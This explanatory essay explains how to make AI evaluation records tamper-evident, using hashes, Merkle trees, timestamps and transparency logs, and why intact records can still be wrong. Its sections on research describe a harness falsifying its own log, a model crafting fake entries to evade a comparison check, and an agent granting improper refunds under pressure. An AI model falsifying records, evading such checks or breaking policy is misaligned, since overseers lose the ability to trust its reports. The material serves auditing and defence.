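The last case is the hardest because the company controls its own staff, servers and backups. If an outside auditor receives the digest on the day of the run, that copy is enough to detect changes in all three cases. A digest stored next to the file is enough only for accidental changes, since a failing disk won't replace the digest with one that matches the damaged file.

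The reviewer should also use her own checking software, because a script supplied by the company could print "unchanged" whatever the file contains. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) presents a system that records an AI application's decisions. The system's guarantees do not cover an attacker who replaces the code, keys, logs and verifier settings together.

### Agreeing on the bytes

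Comparing digests works for a file that nobody rewrites. Problems start when a program loads a result and saves it again, because the same information can take several forms. JSON, a common text format for structured data, permits both of these lines:

```
{"case": "T-0417", "result": "failed", "seconds": 8.0}
{"result":"failed","seconds":8,"case":"T-0417"}
```

They have the same meaning but different digests, so an integrity check would report a change that doesn't matter. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, address this by defining one standard form, which programs produce before they hash or sign the data. The scheme fixes how to write numbers and text, and sorts the fields by name. Both lines then become:

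```
{"case":"T-0417","result":"failed","seconds":8}
```

The scheme is RFC 8785, part of a numbered series of internet specifications. The RFC Editor published it as an independent contribution without endorsing it, and it isn't a candidate for an internet standard. The scheme doesn't remove every difference in how the same text can be stored. For example, "é" can be stored as one character or as an "e" plus an accent, and the two versions look the same on the screen but produce different digests.

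The opposite mistake, encoding two different records as the same bytes, is worse because one digest then fits both. For example, if a program joins the transcript number and the attempt number without a separator, transcript 12, attempt 3 and transcript 1, attempt 23 both become "123". Beshane's system avoids this by writing the fields in a fixed order and putting each field's length in front of it.

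### Signatures

Unlike a digest, a digital signature can be stored beside the file, because someone who changes the file can't easily replace the signature with one that matches. The company creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret, and uses it to compute the signature from the file. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file's exact bytes, but can't use that key to make a new signature.

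If an employee without access to the private key changes a result, the signature no longer matches the file, but the company can change the results and sign the file again. The reviewer also has to get the public key from a source she trusts. If she takes it from the folder that holds the results, an intruder could have replaced the results, the signature and the public key with his own matching set. Beshane's verifier therefore never accepts a key just because it comes with the signature.

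A signature on one record doesn't show whether other records are missing. If the company signs 1,000 records one by one and somebody deletes ten that report failures, the other 990 signatures will still be valid. One signature over the whole file would reveal the deletion, but the company can make it only when the run is over. To make deletions detectable while the log is still growing, the company has to link the records to one another.

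### Hash chains

A hash chain does this by including the previous hash value in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

H is the hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value, such as 256 zeros. In the transcript run, h₁ depends on the first record, h₂ on the first two, and h₁₀₀₀ on all 1,000 and their order. The latest value, called the head, is 32 bytes long with SHA-256, so the company can easily email it to an auditor.

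If someone changes record 417, h₄₁₇ and all 583 values after it change too. If they leave the old values in place, the reviewer finds a mismatch at record 417. If they recompute all the values, which takes a fraction of a second, the chain is consistent again, and the reviewer can detect the change only by comparing the head with an outside copy.

Removing records from the end is even easier. The first 990 records form a valid chain on their own, so an employee can delete the last ten without recomputing anything. To detect the deletion, the reviewer needs to know what the head or the record count was after those ten were written.

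The idea of linking records comes from work on dating documents. In 1991 Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta proposed a timestamping service whose certificates each contained a hash of earlier ones. The service could not later insert a backdated certificate, because the hash in the next certificate, which a customer already held, would not match it.

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey (1999) worked on a different problem, a log on a computer that an intruder may take over. Their computer protects each entry with a secret key, then replaces that key with its hash and erases the old one:

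kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

An intruder who breaks in at entry 600 finds k₆₀₀. He can compute later keys and write false entries from then on, but he can't compute k₅₉₉ from k₆₀₀, so he can't forge the first 599 entries. A trusted machine that holds the first key can verify all of those entries. This protects the company against the intruder, but not a regulator against a company that holds the first key.

### Merkle trees

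A chain is inconvenient if the reviewer wants to check a single record. To connect record 417 to the head, she needs h₄₁₆ and every record from 417 to 1,000, including hundreds that may contain other people's data. In a Merkle tree, she needs one record and a few digests. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the version used here and illustrate it with seven records, relabelled below:

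```
                  root
               /        \
          N1-4            N5-7
         /    \          /    \
     N1-2      N3-4   N5-6     L7
     /  \      /  \   /  \
    L1  L2    L3  L4 L5  L6
```

L1 is the hash of record 1, N1-2 is the hash of L1 and L2 together, and so on up to the root, which depends on every record. Before hashing, the program adds a byte with the value 0 to a record and a byte with the value 1 to a pair of hashes. Without these bytes, someone could present the two hashes under a node as a record.

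Suppose the reviewer has record 4 and knows the root from an outside source. The company sends her L3, N1-2 and N5-7, which together form an inclusion proof. She then computes:

```
L4   = H(0, record 4)
N3-4 = H(1, L3, L4)
N1-4 = H(1, N1-2, N3-4)
root = H(1, N1-4, N5-7)
```

If the result equals the known root, record 4 was in the tree. She has seen none of the other six records.

Each digest in the proof takes her up one level of the tree, and each level has about half as many nodes as the one below, so a proof for n records needs at most log₂ n digests, rounded up. For 1,000 records this is 10 digests, or 320 bytes with SHA-256. For a million it is 20 digests, or 640 bytes. Some proofs are shorter because the tree isn't full. In the transcript run, the proof for T-0417 needs all 10 digests, but the proof for the last record needs only 8.

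The inclusion proof contains the digest of a neighbouring record, L3 in the example, so each record needs a salt to prevent guessing.

A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains the whole earlier one unchanged. Suppose an auditor kept the root when the tree had six records, and a seventh has since been added. The company sends him N1-4, N5-6 and L7, and he computes two roots:

```
old root = H(1, N1-4, N5-6)
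new root = H(1, N1-4, H(1, N5-6, L7))
```

If the first root matches the one he kept and the second matches the one the company shows now, the first six records are the same in both trees. According to Laurie and colleagues, such a proof never needs more than ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 digests. After the company adds the correction entries C-1, C-2 and C-3 to its 1,000 records, the limit for 1,003 entries is 11, but this proof needs only 7, or 224 bytes. The auditor can use it to confirm that the company added the corrections without changing the original results, but not whether the corrections were justified.

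Laurie and colleagues note that their tree is essentially Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach's "history tree", except that the two designs handle trees that aren't full differently. Crosby and Wallach proposed the history tree in 2009 so that auditors could check, without downloading the whole log, that it contained an event and that its current version extended an earlier one.

### Trusted timestamps

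The time in an evidence record comes from the company's own clock, which the company can set to any date. The company can use a timestamping service to get a date that others can rely on. Under RFC 3161, the usual protocol, the company sends the service a digest, and the service returns a signed token containing the digest and the current time. The service never sees the record. If the company sends the root of the Merkle tree, one token covers all 1,000 records. Gondrom (2007) describes this arrangement for archives.

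The token proves that the record existed by the time shown in it. It doesn't prove that the record was new, because anyone can have a ten-year-old file timestamped today. But a company that invents a record in December and dates it September 14 can't get a September token for it unless the timestamping service helps.

Timestamps are also useful before the run, because the list of cases in scope and any plan for dealing with varying answers have to be older than the results. If the company had its list timestamped on September 1, the reviewer doesn't need to take its word for the date. However, the company could have obtained tokens for three different lists that day and shown her only the one with the best results, and she couldn't tell from that list's token that the others exist.

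The company can sign the record before or after it gets the token. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens* (Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, 2026) supports both orders in COSE, a compact format for signed data. If the company signs first, the timestamp covers the signature and shows that the company signed before its key expired or leaked, which helps the signature stay usable for longer. If the company gets the token first, the signature covers the timestamp, which shows that the data existed before the company signed it.

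### Outside logs and witnesses

None of these methods prevents the company from keeping two logs. It could show a log with 60 failures to a regulator and one with 20 to a customer. Both logs could have valid chains, valid signatures and timestamps from the same afternoon. The regulator and the customer would notice only if they compared the heads of their chains.

Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, claims a property called non-equivocation. The proof shows that two different logs can't in practice have the same head. The two readers can therefore detect a difference by comparing heads, but the company can still give them different logs.

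One remedy is a public log that both readers consult. Certificate Transparency does this for the certificates that identify websites. Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue, and the log's operator returns a signed timestamp for each one as a promise to add it to the log. Anyone who holds a timestamp can later request an inclusion proof, and the operator's failure to supply it is evidence of a fault. Website owners can watch the log for certificates they didn't request.

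The operator of the public log could also show different versions of it to different people. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this, conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and leave stronger protection to other work. One option is a witness, an independent party that signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof from the last root it signed. The company's auditor could be the witness and would need very little storage. Both readers would have to insist on the same witness's signature, because otherwise the company could use a different witness for each version.

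The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has extended the idea beyond certificates. Its working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) published its main specification in June 2026. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, use software components as their examples but make the design independent of content. For the transcript run, it would work like this:

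1. The company signs a statement that contains the root for the run of September 14.
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks the signature and its own published rules for accepting statements.
3. The service adds the statement to a log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains it.
4. A reviewer checks the receipt offline, with a public key she already has.

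The specification requires that nobody can change, delete or reorder statements in the log, and that everyone with access sees the same sequence. The company can submit a digest if the material is too large or sensitive to send. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), also published in June, specifies the format of the receipt.

A company can still choose which statements to register. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise readers to reject a signed statement if they can't find a receipt from a service they trust. This would stop the company from getting readers to accept an unregistered record, but not from running the check five times and registering only the best run. To prevent that, the company would have to register each run before it starts, so that readers could notice a missing result.

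The work is unfinished. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed a specification for communicating with transparency services as approved and in editing. A format for receipts from one type of log was due for a decision on December 17, and the group had just posted a first draft of a format for another type. The page also lists 39 related documents, nearly all of them individuals' drafts that the group has not adopted. Anyone may submit such a draft, so the long list shows interest but not agreement. Many of the drafts concern the actions of AI agents. One covers evaluation criteria fixed before a run, and another covers completeness in logs that store only digests. Both would suit evidence records.

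### Which method detects what

| Event | What detects it | Condition | What misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | Digest, signature, chain or tree | The editor can't replace the comparison value or sign again | A digest beside the file |
| Deleted entry | Chain, tree, or digest of the whole file | As above | Separate signatures on each record |
| Removed final entries | Outside copy of the head or root | It dates from after those entries | The chain by itself |
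| Whole log rebuilt | Outside copy of an earlier head or root | The reviewer knows it exists and uses it | The chain; a signature, if the rebuilder has the key |
| Backdating | Timestamp or outside log | The reviewer requires a token or receipt from near the stated date | The company's own clock and signature |
| Stolen key | Timestamp or outside log | The date of the theft is known, or the owner watches the log | A signature by itself |
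| Two versions for two readers | Comparison of heads, shared log or witness | Both readers use the same log or witness | Anything each reader checks alone |

A signature made by a thief with a stolen key is mathematically identical to the owner's, so no one can tell them apart by checking the signature alone. If the company knows that the key leaked on October 3, it can still rely on records with an outside timestamp from before that date and treat later ones as doubtful. If it doesn't know about the theft, it may discover it by watching the log for statements it never made. In SCITT, a transparency service whose own key leaks can go back to its log as it stood before the leak and issue new receipts with a new key.

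A small company doesn't need all of these methods. It could build a Merkle tree over its records, sign the root, have it timestamped, and email the root and the number of records to its auditor on the same day. That covers every event in the table except the company giving another reader a second version of the records. That reader could detect the second version by asking the auditor for the root.

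### What recent systems cost

Three developers published measurements of such systems in 2026. Each tested their own software, on different machines, so the figures show the order of magnitude but not which system is fastest:

| System | Operation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | Add one event to a hash chain | 22.4 microseconds |
| AuditWeave | Verify a chain of 100,000 events | 1.21 seconds |
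| Constant-size evidence structures | Hash and sign one event, single thread | 28.4 microseconds |
| Decision receipts | Write and sign without waiting for the disk | 142 microseconds |
| Decision receipts | Write and sign after waiting for the disk | 16.0 milliseconds |
| Decision receipts | Build and sign a tree for 100,000 records | 97 milliseconds |

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library that stores each step of a workflow as an event, with links to the events it relied on. A reviewer can follow these links from a conclusion back to the source documents. Adding an event takes 93 times as long as adding it to an ordinary list, but the total for 1,000 transcripts is still about 22 milliseconds. The judge model took eight seconds for T-0417 alone.

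Nakrani made 2,000 random changes to finished chains, 500 each of edits, reorderings, deletions and insertions. The software detected them all. This follows from the design, so the test mainly shows that the code has no obvious faults. Nakrani did not test the removal of final entries separately. He states that someone who controls the storage can recompute the whole chain, and he leaves publishing the head externally to future work. In its published form, AuditWeave therefore protects against a careless or poorly equipped editor but not against the company that runs it.

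Kao's system gives every event an evidence item of the same size, so that the size doesn't reveal what happened. In a clinical trial, for example, a long log entry might reveal that a patient had a scan, even if the entry is encrypted. Each item consists of a fixed number of digests, typically 8 to 12, for things like the input, the output and the model version, and the system signs them together. Kao proves that an attacker can't substitute a different event without finding two inputs with the same digest or forging a signature. The proof assumes that different events always differ in at least one field before hashing, which depends on how the fields are designed. In tests with artificial events, the system handled about 280,000 events per second on 16 processor cores, eight times as many as with one thread.

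Beshane deals with the risk that a record may never reach the disk, which would leave nothing to check. An operating system usually holds new data in memory for a moment before writing it to disk. If a program reports "recorded" and the power fails in that moment, the record is lost. The Beshane system issues a signed receipt for each decision, stating whether the program waited for the data to reach the disk. Waiting makes each decision about 113 times slower and limits the system to about 240 decisions a second. That would matter for a busy online service, but the company's 1,000 transcripts would take only about four seconds.

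A customer who keeps a receipt can later demand the matching record. The system doesn't protect against an operator who restores an older, valid copy of the whole folder, or who signs two versions of the history. It also has no procedure for withdrawing a leaked key. Beshane acknowledges that the released software for an earlier version did not reproduce its published performance claims. He removed that version's cryptographic proof component, which was a dummy.

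### Keeping records verifiable for years

How long a record has to last depends partly on the law. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems apply, Articles 19 and 26 will require providers and users to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 18 will also require providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. That documentation includes test logs and test reports, so an evidence record from a provider's own testing may have to be kept for ten years.

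The transcript check might count as high-risk if the company used it to evaluate its agents, because the Act's list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers. Beshane cites the Act's rule on automatic record keeping but cautions that logging alone doesn't meet the Act's requirements for human oversight.

One signature and one timestamp are enough for a record kept for six months. Over ten years, the certificate behind the timestamp may expire, and researchers may find weaknesses in the hash function. If someone could construct a second file with the same digest, the old timestamp would match both files, and a reviewer couldn't tell which one existed in 2026.

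The remedy is to renew the timestamp while the old one is still sound. The IETF's *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, or RFC 4998, standardises how to do this. (It uses "evidence record" in a narrower sense, for the timestamps that prove a file's existence.) Brandner and Hunter (2004), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an early draft, distinguish two kinds of renewal. In the company's case, they might look like this:

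```
2026   token 1 covers the root of the tree
2031   token 2 covers token 1
2036   token 3 covers new digests of all records,
       together with tokens 1 and 2
```

At the 2031 renewal, token 1's certificate is about to expire but the hash function is still safe, so the company only has to have token 1 timestamped. In 2036 the hash function is weakening, so the company has to hash all its records again with a new function. To do this, it needs the records themselves, not just their digests. *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, part of the documentation for the widely used cryptography library Bouncy Castle, describes functions for both kinds of renewal.

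The company has to renew the token before forgeries become possible. If it renews later, the new token will prove only that the file existed on the day of the renewal, when it could already have been a forgery. Someone therefore has to be responsible for renewing on time, and that person may have left the company in ten years.

### Deleting personal data from a log

The agent read out the neighbour's telephone number in T-0417. Suppose the neighbour asks the company to erase it in November 2026. EU data protection law gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions such as when another law requires the company to keep the data. If the company has to comply and the chain was computed from the full text of the transcript, removing the number breaks the chain at that record, and a reviewer would see the same mismatch as if someone had tampered with it.

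The company can avoid this by planning for deletion before the run. It keeps the transcript, the completed prompt, the tool reply and the raw output outside the chain, and puts only a salted digest of each into the chained record. To erase T-0417, it deletes those files and their salts, and leaves the digests in place. The chain still verifies, because nothing in it has changed. Without the salts, nobody can test guesses at the telephone number against the digests. The company then adds an entry to the log:

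```
entry       D-1
deleted     transcript, prompt, tool reply, raw output
            and salts for T-0417
kept        salted digests, result, times
reason      erasure request of 2026-11-03
author      R. Osei
approver    L. Brandt, data protection officer
time        2026-11-10, 09:30 UTC
```

The same method works in a Merkle tree, where the deleted record's digest stays in place. Gondrom also notes that deleting one file doesn't affect the proofs for the others.

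The deletion is complete only if no copies remain. Backups may still hold the transcript, and a reviewer who received the salt has to delete it as well. Whether the remaining digest counts as personal data is a legal question that depends partly on whether anyone can link it to a person. Nothing personal should go into an outside log, because its rules forbid removing entries. Birkholz and colleagues tell submitters to check statements for personal information first, and warn that even a log of digests can reveal the order in which someone created and uploaded files.

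As with any deleted transcript, the reviewer can still count T-0417 but can't rerun the check on it. The company also can't hash the deleted text with a new function in 2036, so the old digest will stop being useful once the old hash function is no longer secure.

The company could also use erasure to hide tampering. If it deletes 40 of its 60 failed transcripts and only five of its 850 passes, each deletion may have a proper entry and a plausible reason, but the reviewer can no longer examine most of the failures. She should compare the deletion rates for passes and failures, and ask to see the deletion requests. A fixed schedule that deletes all transcripts after the same period gives the company less opportunity to choose which ones to delete.

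## Why an unchanged record can still be wrong

Suppose the company emailed the root of its Merkle tree to the auditor on September 14. The tree covers the ten transcripts that failed only because rubric 3.1 treated the public telephone number as personal data. A year later the root will still match, even though those ten original results are wrong.

An integrity check compares a record with an earlier version of the same record. Whether a result is correct depends on other comparisons: the record has to match what happened during the run, and the check has to match the rule. The rule may also fail to match what the reader wants to know. A record can therefore be wrong in at least four ways without any change to its digest:

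| Failure | Example in the transcript run |
|---|---|
| False entry | The judge model replies FAIL, but the program stores "passed" |
| Omitted event | The program discards a reply, asks again, and stores only the second reply |
| Faulty check | Rubric 3.1 treats the company's own number as personal data |
| Sound check of the wrong question | A caller pretends to be a customer, and the agent reads that customer's address to him |

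In the last example, the rubric lets agents read callers' own details back to them, and nothing in the transcript shows that the caller lied. "Passed" is the correct result under the rubric. But a manager can't use that result to find out whether strangers can obtain customers' addresses.

### Software that writes its own record

In an AI agent, a program called a harness passes the language model's requests to the tools, returns the answers, and writes the record of the run. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks whether someone who was not present can check such a record. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct doesn't prove what it did.

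Dai and colleagues searched the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen frameworks keep no such record. Three keep an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the framework itself writes the log and computes the checksum. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line for each. A second model, from another company, agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks and gave the other partial credit. People rechecked only other properties in the audit, and agreed with the first model in 26 of 33 cases. This was one case short of the 80% agreement that Dai and colleagues had required beforehand, so they make no claims about those properties.

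Next, they added a hash chain to a harness called aider and had it falsify its record during the run. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness computed it from the false record. Similarly, if the company's program misreads a FAIL, it would compute the hash of "passed".

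Records can also be missing events when nobody has altered them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 records lacked tool calls the model had made. Everything in such a record can be true, and a reader can't tell that anything is missing. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

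### What careful readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a reviewer can spot a false record by reading it closely. They had five harnesses run 14 short programming tasks, and gave the records to three language models and a panel of people. For 115 records they also made a copy with one entry removed, changed or added. They refined these alterations until a strong model shown both versions side by side could pick out the altered one no more often than chance. Cruder changes would probably be easier to notice.

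| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flags 85% of altered records, but its many false alarms make that result less impressive. If ten of 1,000 records were altered, Gemini would flag eight or nine of them and about 416 sound ones, while Claude would flag five of them and about 50 sound ones.

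With the record, the models correctly named the software fault the agent was dealing with in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. But when they labelled the passages they cited, they overstated the share supported by something other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. A confident, well-referenced review of a record may therefore rest mostly on the agent's own account.

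### A second writer

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second account, which they call the ledger. Any harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so they placed loggers at those two points, outside the harness's control. One logger records every request to the model and every reply, and the other records every process that starts and every file that changes.

A program then compares the ledger with the record. The harness left out any entry that appears only in the ledger, and added or changed any entry that appears only in the record. Each record format needs a short rule for splitting the file into entries and a list of exemptions for text that the harness may write itself.

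In the strictest test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules before running three harnesses 84 times with GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations: 29 of 30 removals, 16 of 17 changes and all 19 additions. The check for added or changed entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered records, though with so few records its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. The check for omissions reported missing tool calls in 15 of the unaltered records, and SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls.

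In an earlier test, the comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations in five record formats, but with the exemptions named beforehand it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. After Dai and colleagues extended the list of exemptions, it flagged only one original. Applying the method to a new harness will probably require similar changes to the list.

A model that knew the rules also tried to get 100 invented entries past the comparison, in two rounds. It succeeded 35 times against the original check. A stricter version, repaired after the first round, caught all 50 attempts in the second.

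The ledger records whether a process reported success or failure, but not what the process printed. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger doesn't contain its text. The ledger's operator could also rewrite it. For the 84 runs, Dai and colleagues ruled this out by retrieving the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, which matched the ledger byte for byte. However, not every provider keeps such copies. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, and a single team ran them all.

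The company could do something similar by sending its calls to the judge model through a logging server the auditor controls. The reviewer would then find any FAIL that the program had stored as "passed" and any reply it had discarded. She still wouldn't know whether FAIL was the right verdict, because the ledger shows only that the judge model gave it.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Even a complete and truthful record may describe a faulty check. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each with tests that automatically check whether a model's code solves it. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

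OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, those that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the audited problems were flawed:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems |
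|---|---|---|
| Tests require a detail of the code that the task doesn't specify | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests require functions beyond those in the task | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, although the task never mentions that name. A working solution that uses another name fails. In a second problem, the original programmers fixed three faults at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

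Evaluators who ran these tests could have kept an exemplary record, with the exact code, test version and output. All the digests would match, and the same code would normally fail the tests again. To find the flaws, people had to compare the tests with the task descriptions.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems its model had trouble with, and unfair tests are one cause of trouble. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall share would be 82 of 500, or 16.4%. The audit is also unlikely to have found many tests that accept wrong code, since models would mostly have passed those tests.

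### Correct results that answer another question

OpenAI's audit also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some problems, which indicates that the models had been trained on those problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in some cases perhaps by using details from its training that the descriptions left out.

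If a model's code passes a fair test, "passed" is correct even if the model remembered the answer. But most people take the score to show how well the model would handle new problems, which the test doesn't measure. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended that other developers do the same.

An evaluation can also omit a condition that matters in use. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined τ-Bench Airline, which tests AI agents as customer service staff. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on its usual measure, the share of tasks that an agent would complete in every one of several attempts. But in 13 tasks where the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the airline's policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.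 An airline that compared only the scores would miss this difference.

### The Post Office's sealed audit data

Sometimes a protected record exists but the people who act on the results don't consult it. Subpostmasters, who ran branches for Britain's Post Office, had to pay for shortfalls in accounts kept on Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. A group of 555 sued the Post Office, and in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019) a High Court judge ruled on whether Horizon was reliable.

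In the judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), the judge found that the original Horizon was not robust and that the robustness of its successor's first version was questionable. Both sides' experts agreed that the version in use at the time of the trial was far more robust.

Horizon had a sealed audit store, meant to prevent anyone from changing the data stored in it. The judge called this data the best available evidence of what had happened on the system, partly because it recorded every key that staff pressed in a branch. In disputes, however, the Post Office often relied on separate management data called Credence. Auditors had found that several Credence users could change its reports without any documented request, test or approval.

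Credence and the audit data differed on a payment at the Lepton branch in October 2012. According to Credence, the subpostmaster had reversed a customer's £76.09 telephone bill payment. He paid the Post Office that amount but denied the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. The audit data showed that he had not reversed the payment. If he hadn't persisted, the Post Office would have kept money it was not entitled to.

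Fujitsu charged for audit data requests above a yearly allowance, and some Post Office documents suggest that the cost discouraged staff from asking. The judge did not accept this as a reason for failing to consult the data when a subpostmaster faced suspension, dismissal or prosecution. He also rejected the idea that reading the data would mean "cracking open" the store, since people keep audit data so they can read it.

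The audit data could show what someone had entered at the counter, but the seal on the store couldn't show that Horizon had processed the entry correctly. The court found many bugs in the system, and even the Post Office's expert accepted 11. The judge based these findings on Fujitsu's internal fault reports, testimony from its current and former engineers, and what subpostmasters had seen in their branches.

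He also thought it necessary to know how often people had successfully challenged the Post Office's corrections to branch accounts, but Post Office witnesses said nobody had kept those figures. The company should therefore record every challenge to a result, such as an agent's objection to a failed transcript, and its outcome.

### Attested execution

A reviewer may also want proof of which model and rubric produced a result. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a way to provide it for public funding agencies. An agency that uses a model to help assess applications may want to hide the model and rubric so that applicants can't tailor their texts to them. Applicants, on the other hand, want evidence that the agency used what it had declared. The proposal would work like this:

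1. The agency publishes digests of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software in a public log.
2. It records a digest of the application as submitted, removes invisible content such as hidden instructions to the model, and records a digest of the cleaned text.
3. A processor loads the approved files into a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The processor computes a digest of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. This step is called remote attestation.
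4. The model assesses the application inside the protected area. Software there signs the assessment together with the digests and an outside timestamp.

An auditor can compare the digest from step 3 with the published digests without seeing the model or the rubric. She can verify that the declared versions ran, that the agency started from the file the applicant submitted, and that nobody changed the assessment afterwards.

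The assessment itself may still be poor. Bicakci points out that attestation would work equally well with a badly trained model, a biased one or a flawed rubric. The auditor also has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and the cleaning step may miss hidden instructions. If the agency alone maintains the list of approved versions, it has a conflict of interest. The paper presents only a design, with no working system or measurements of speed and cost.

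For the transcript run, attestation would have proved which model the provider served, whereas statistical tests can establish this only with some uncertainty. It would also have proved that rubric 3.1 was in use, but it would not have prevented the ten false alarms.

### Rechecking a random sample

To find out how often the check is wrong, someone has to compare its results with the transcripts. Reading only the failures would miss disclosures that the judge model overlooked, so the company also randomly selects 100 of the 850 original passes. A person reads them and finds a disclosure in four of them.

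The estimated error rate among the passes is therefore 4%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method, runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%:

| | Lower limit | Estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate among the passes | 1.6% | 4% | 9.8% |
| Missed disclosures in all 850 | 13 | 34 | 84 |
| Disclosures in the 910 decided transcripts | 63 | 84 | 134 |
| Share of those that the check found | 79% | 60% | 37% |

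The last two rows also count the 50 failures that remained after the company corrected the ten false alarms. An error rate of 4% among passes means the check probably missed about 40% of the disclosures. Disclosures are rare and passes are many, so even a small error rate adds up to a large share of the disclosures.

Reading more transcripts narrows the interval. If the person had read 400 passes and found 16 errors, the interval would be 2.5% to 6.4%. If they had read 100 and found no errors, the upper limit would still be about 3.7%, or 31 missed disclosures.

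The person should not know which transcripts passed, because this may influence her judgement. The company could mix the 100 passes with some failures and remove the results. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of blinding, and advises using several people when the question is subjective. Even careful readers make mistakes. For example, the experts who originally reviewed SWE-bench Verified missed some flawed problems.

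### Planted cases and a second method

A random sample of passes contains few disclosures, so it gives only a rough estimate of how many the check misses. The company can include transcripts with known answers in the next run. If it plants 50 invented disclosures and the judge model finds 40, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 89%. Dubois and colleagues similarly suggest synthetic cases when a category is rare in the real data.

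The result is useful only if the planted transcripts are as difficult as real ones. A transcript in which the agent announces "Here is another customer's address" would make the check look better than it is. The judge model also shouldn't be able to recognise the planted transcripts by their style. The company should keep the answer key away from the people who run the check and leave the planted cases out of the reported counts. It can give the auditor a salted digest of the key before the run, so that nobody can later change an answer unnoticed.

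Another option is to look for the same disclosures with a different method. A program could search the 910 decided transcripts for every address and telephone number in the customer database, and a person could read each match. Suppose this turns up 57 genuine disclosures, of which 34 are among the 50 that the judge model found. If the two methods miss cases independently, the total is approximately:

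50 × 57 ÷ 34 ≈ 84

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The two methods together found 50 + 57 − 34 = 73 disclosures, so by this estimate they missed about 11. The real number is probably higher, because some disclosures are hard for both methods to find. For example, an agent who says "the usual address, number 14" gives both the search and the judge model little evidence of a disclosure.

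A rerun of the same judge model doesn't count as a second method. Dubois and colleagues recommend combining different detection methods, such as language models, keyword searches and fixed rules, and having people review the cases where the methods disagree.

### Reading the logs

Researchers can use a log to find out why a result is wrong, which they can't do with a pass rate alone. Kirgis and colleagues define log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, actions and outputs. In τ-Bench Airline, they began with tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then used language models to judge from the logs whether each attempt deserved a pass, and checked every task by hand.

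A review of 50 airline tasks found errors in 25. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. Without these 25 tasks, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the excluded tasks. The review started from unexpected failures, so it was less likely to find tasks that are too easy to pass, and the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

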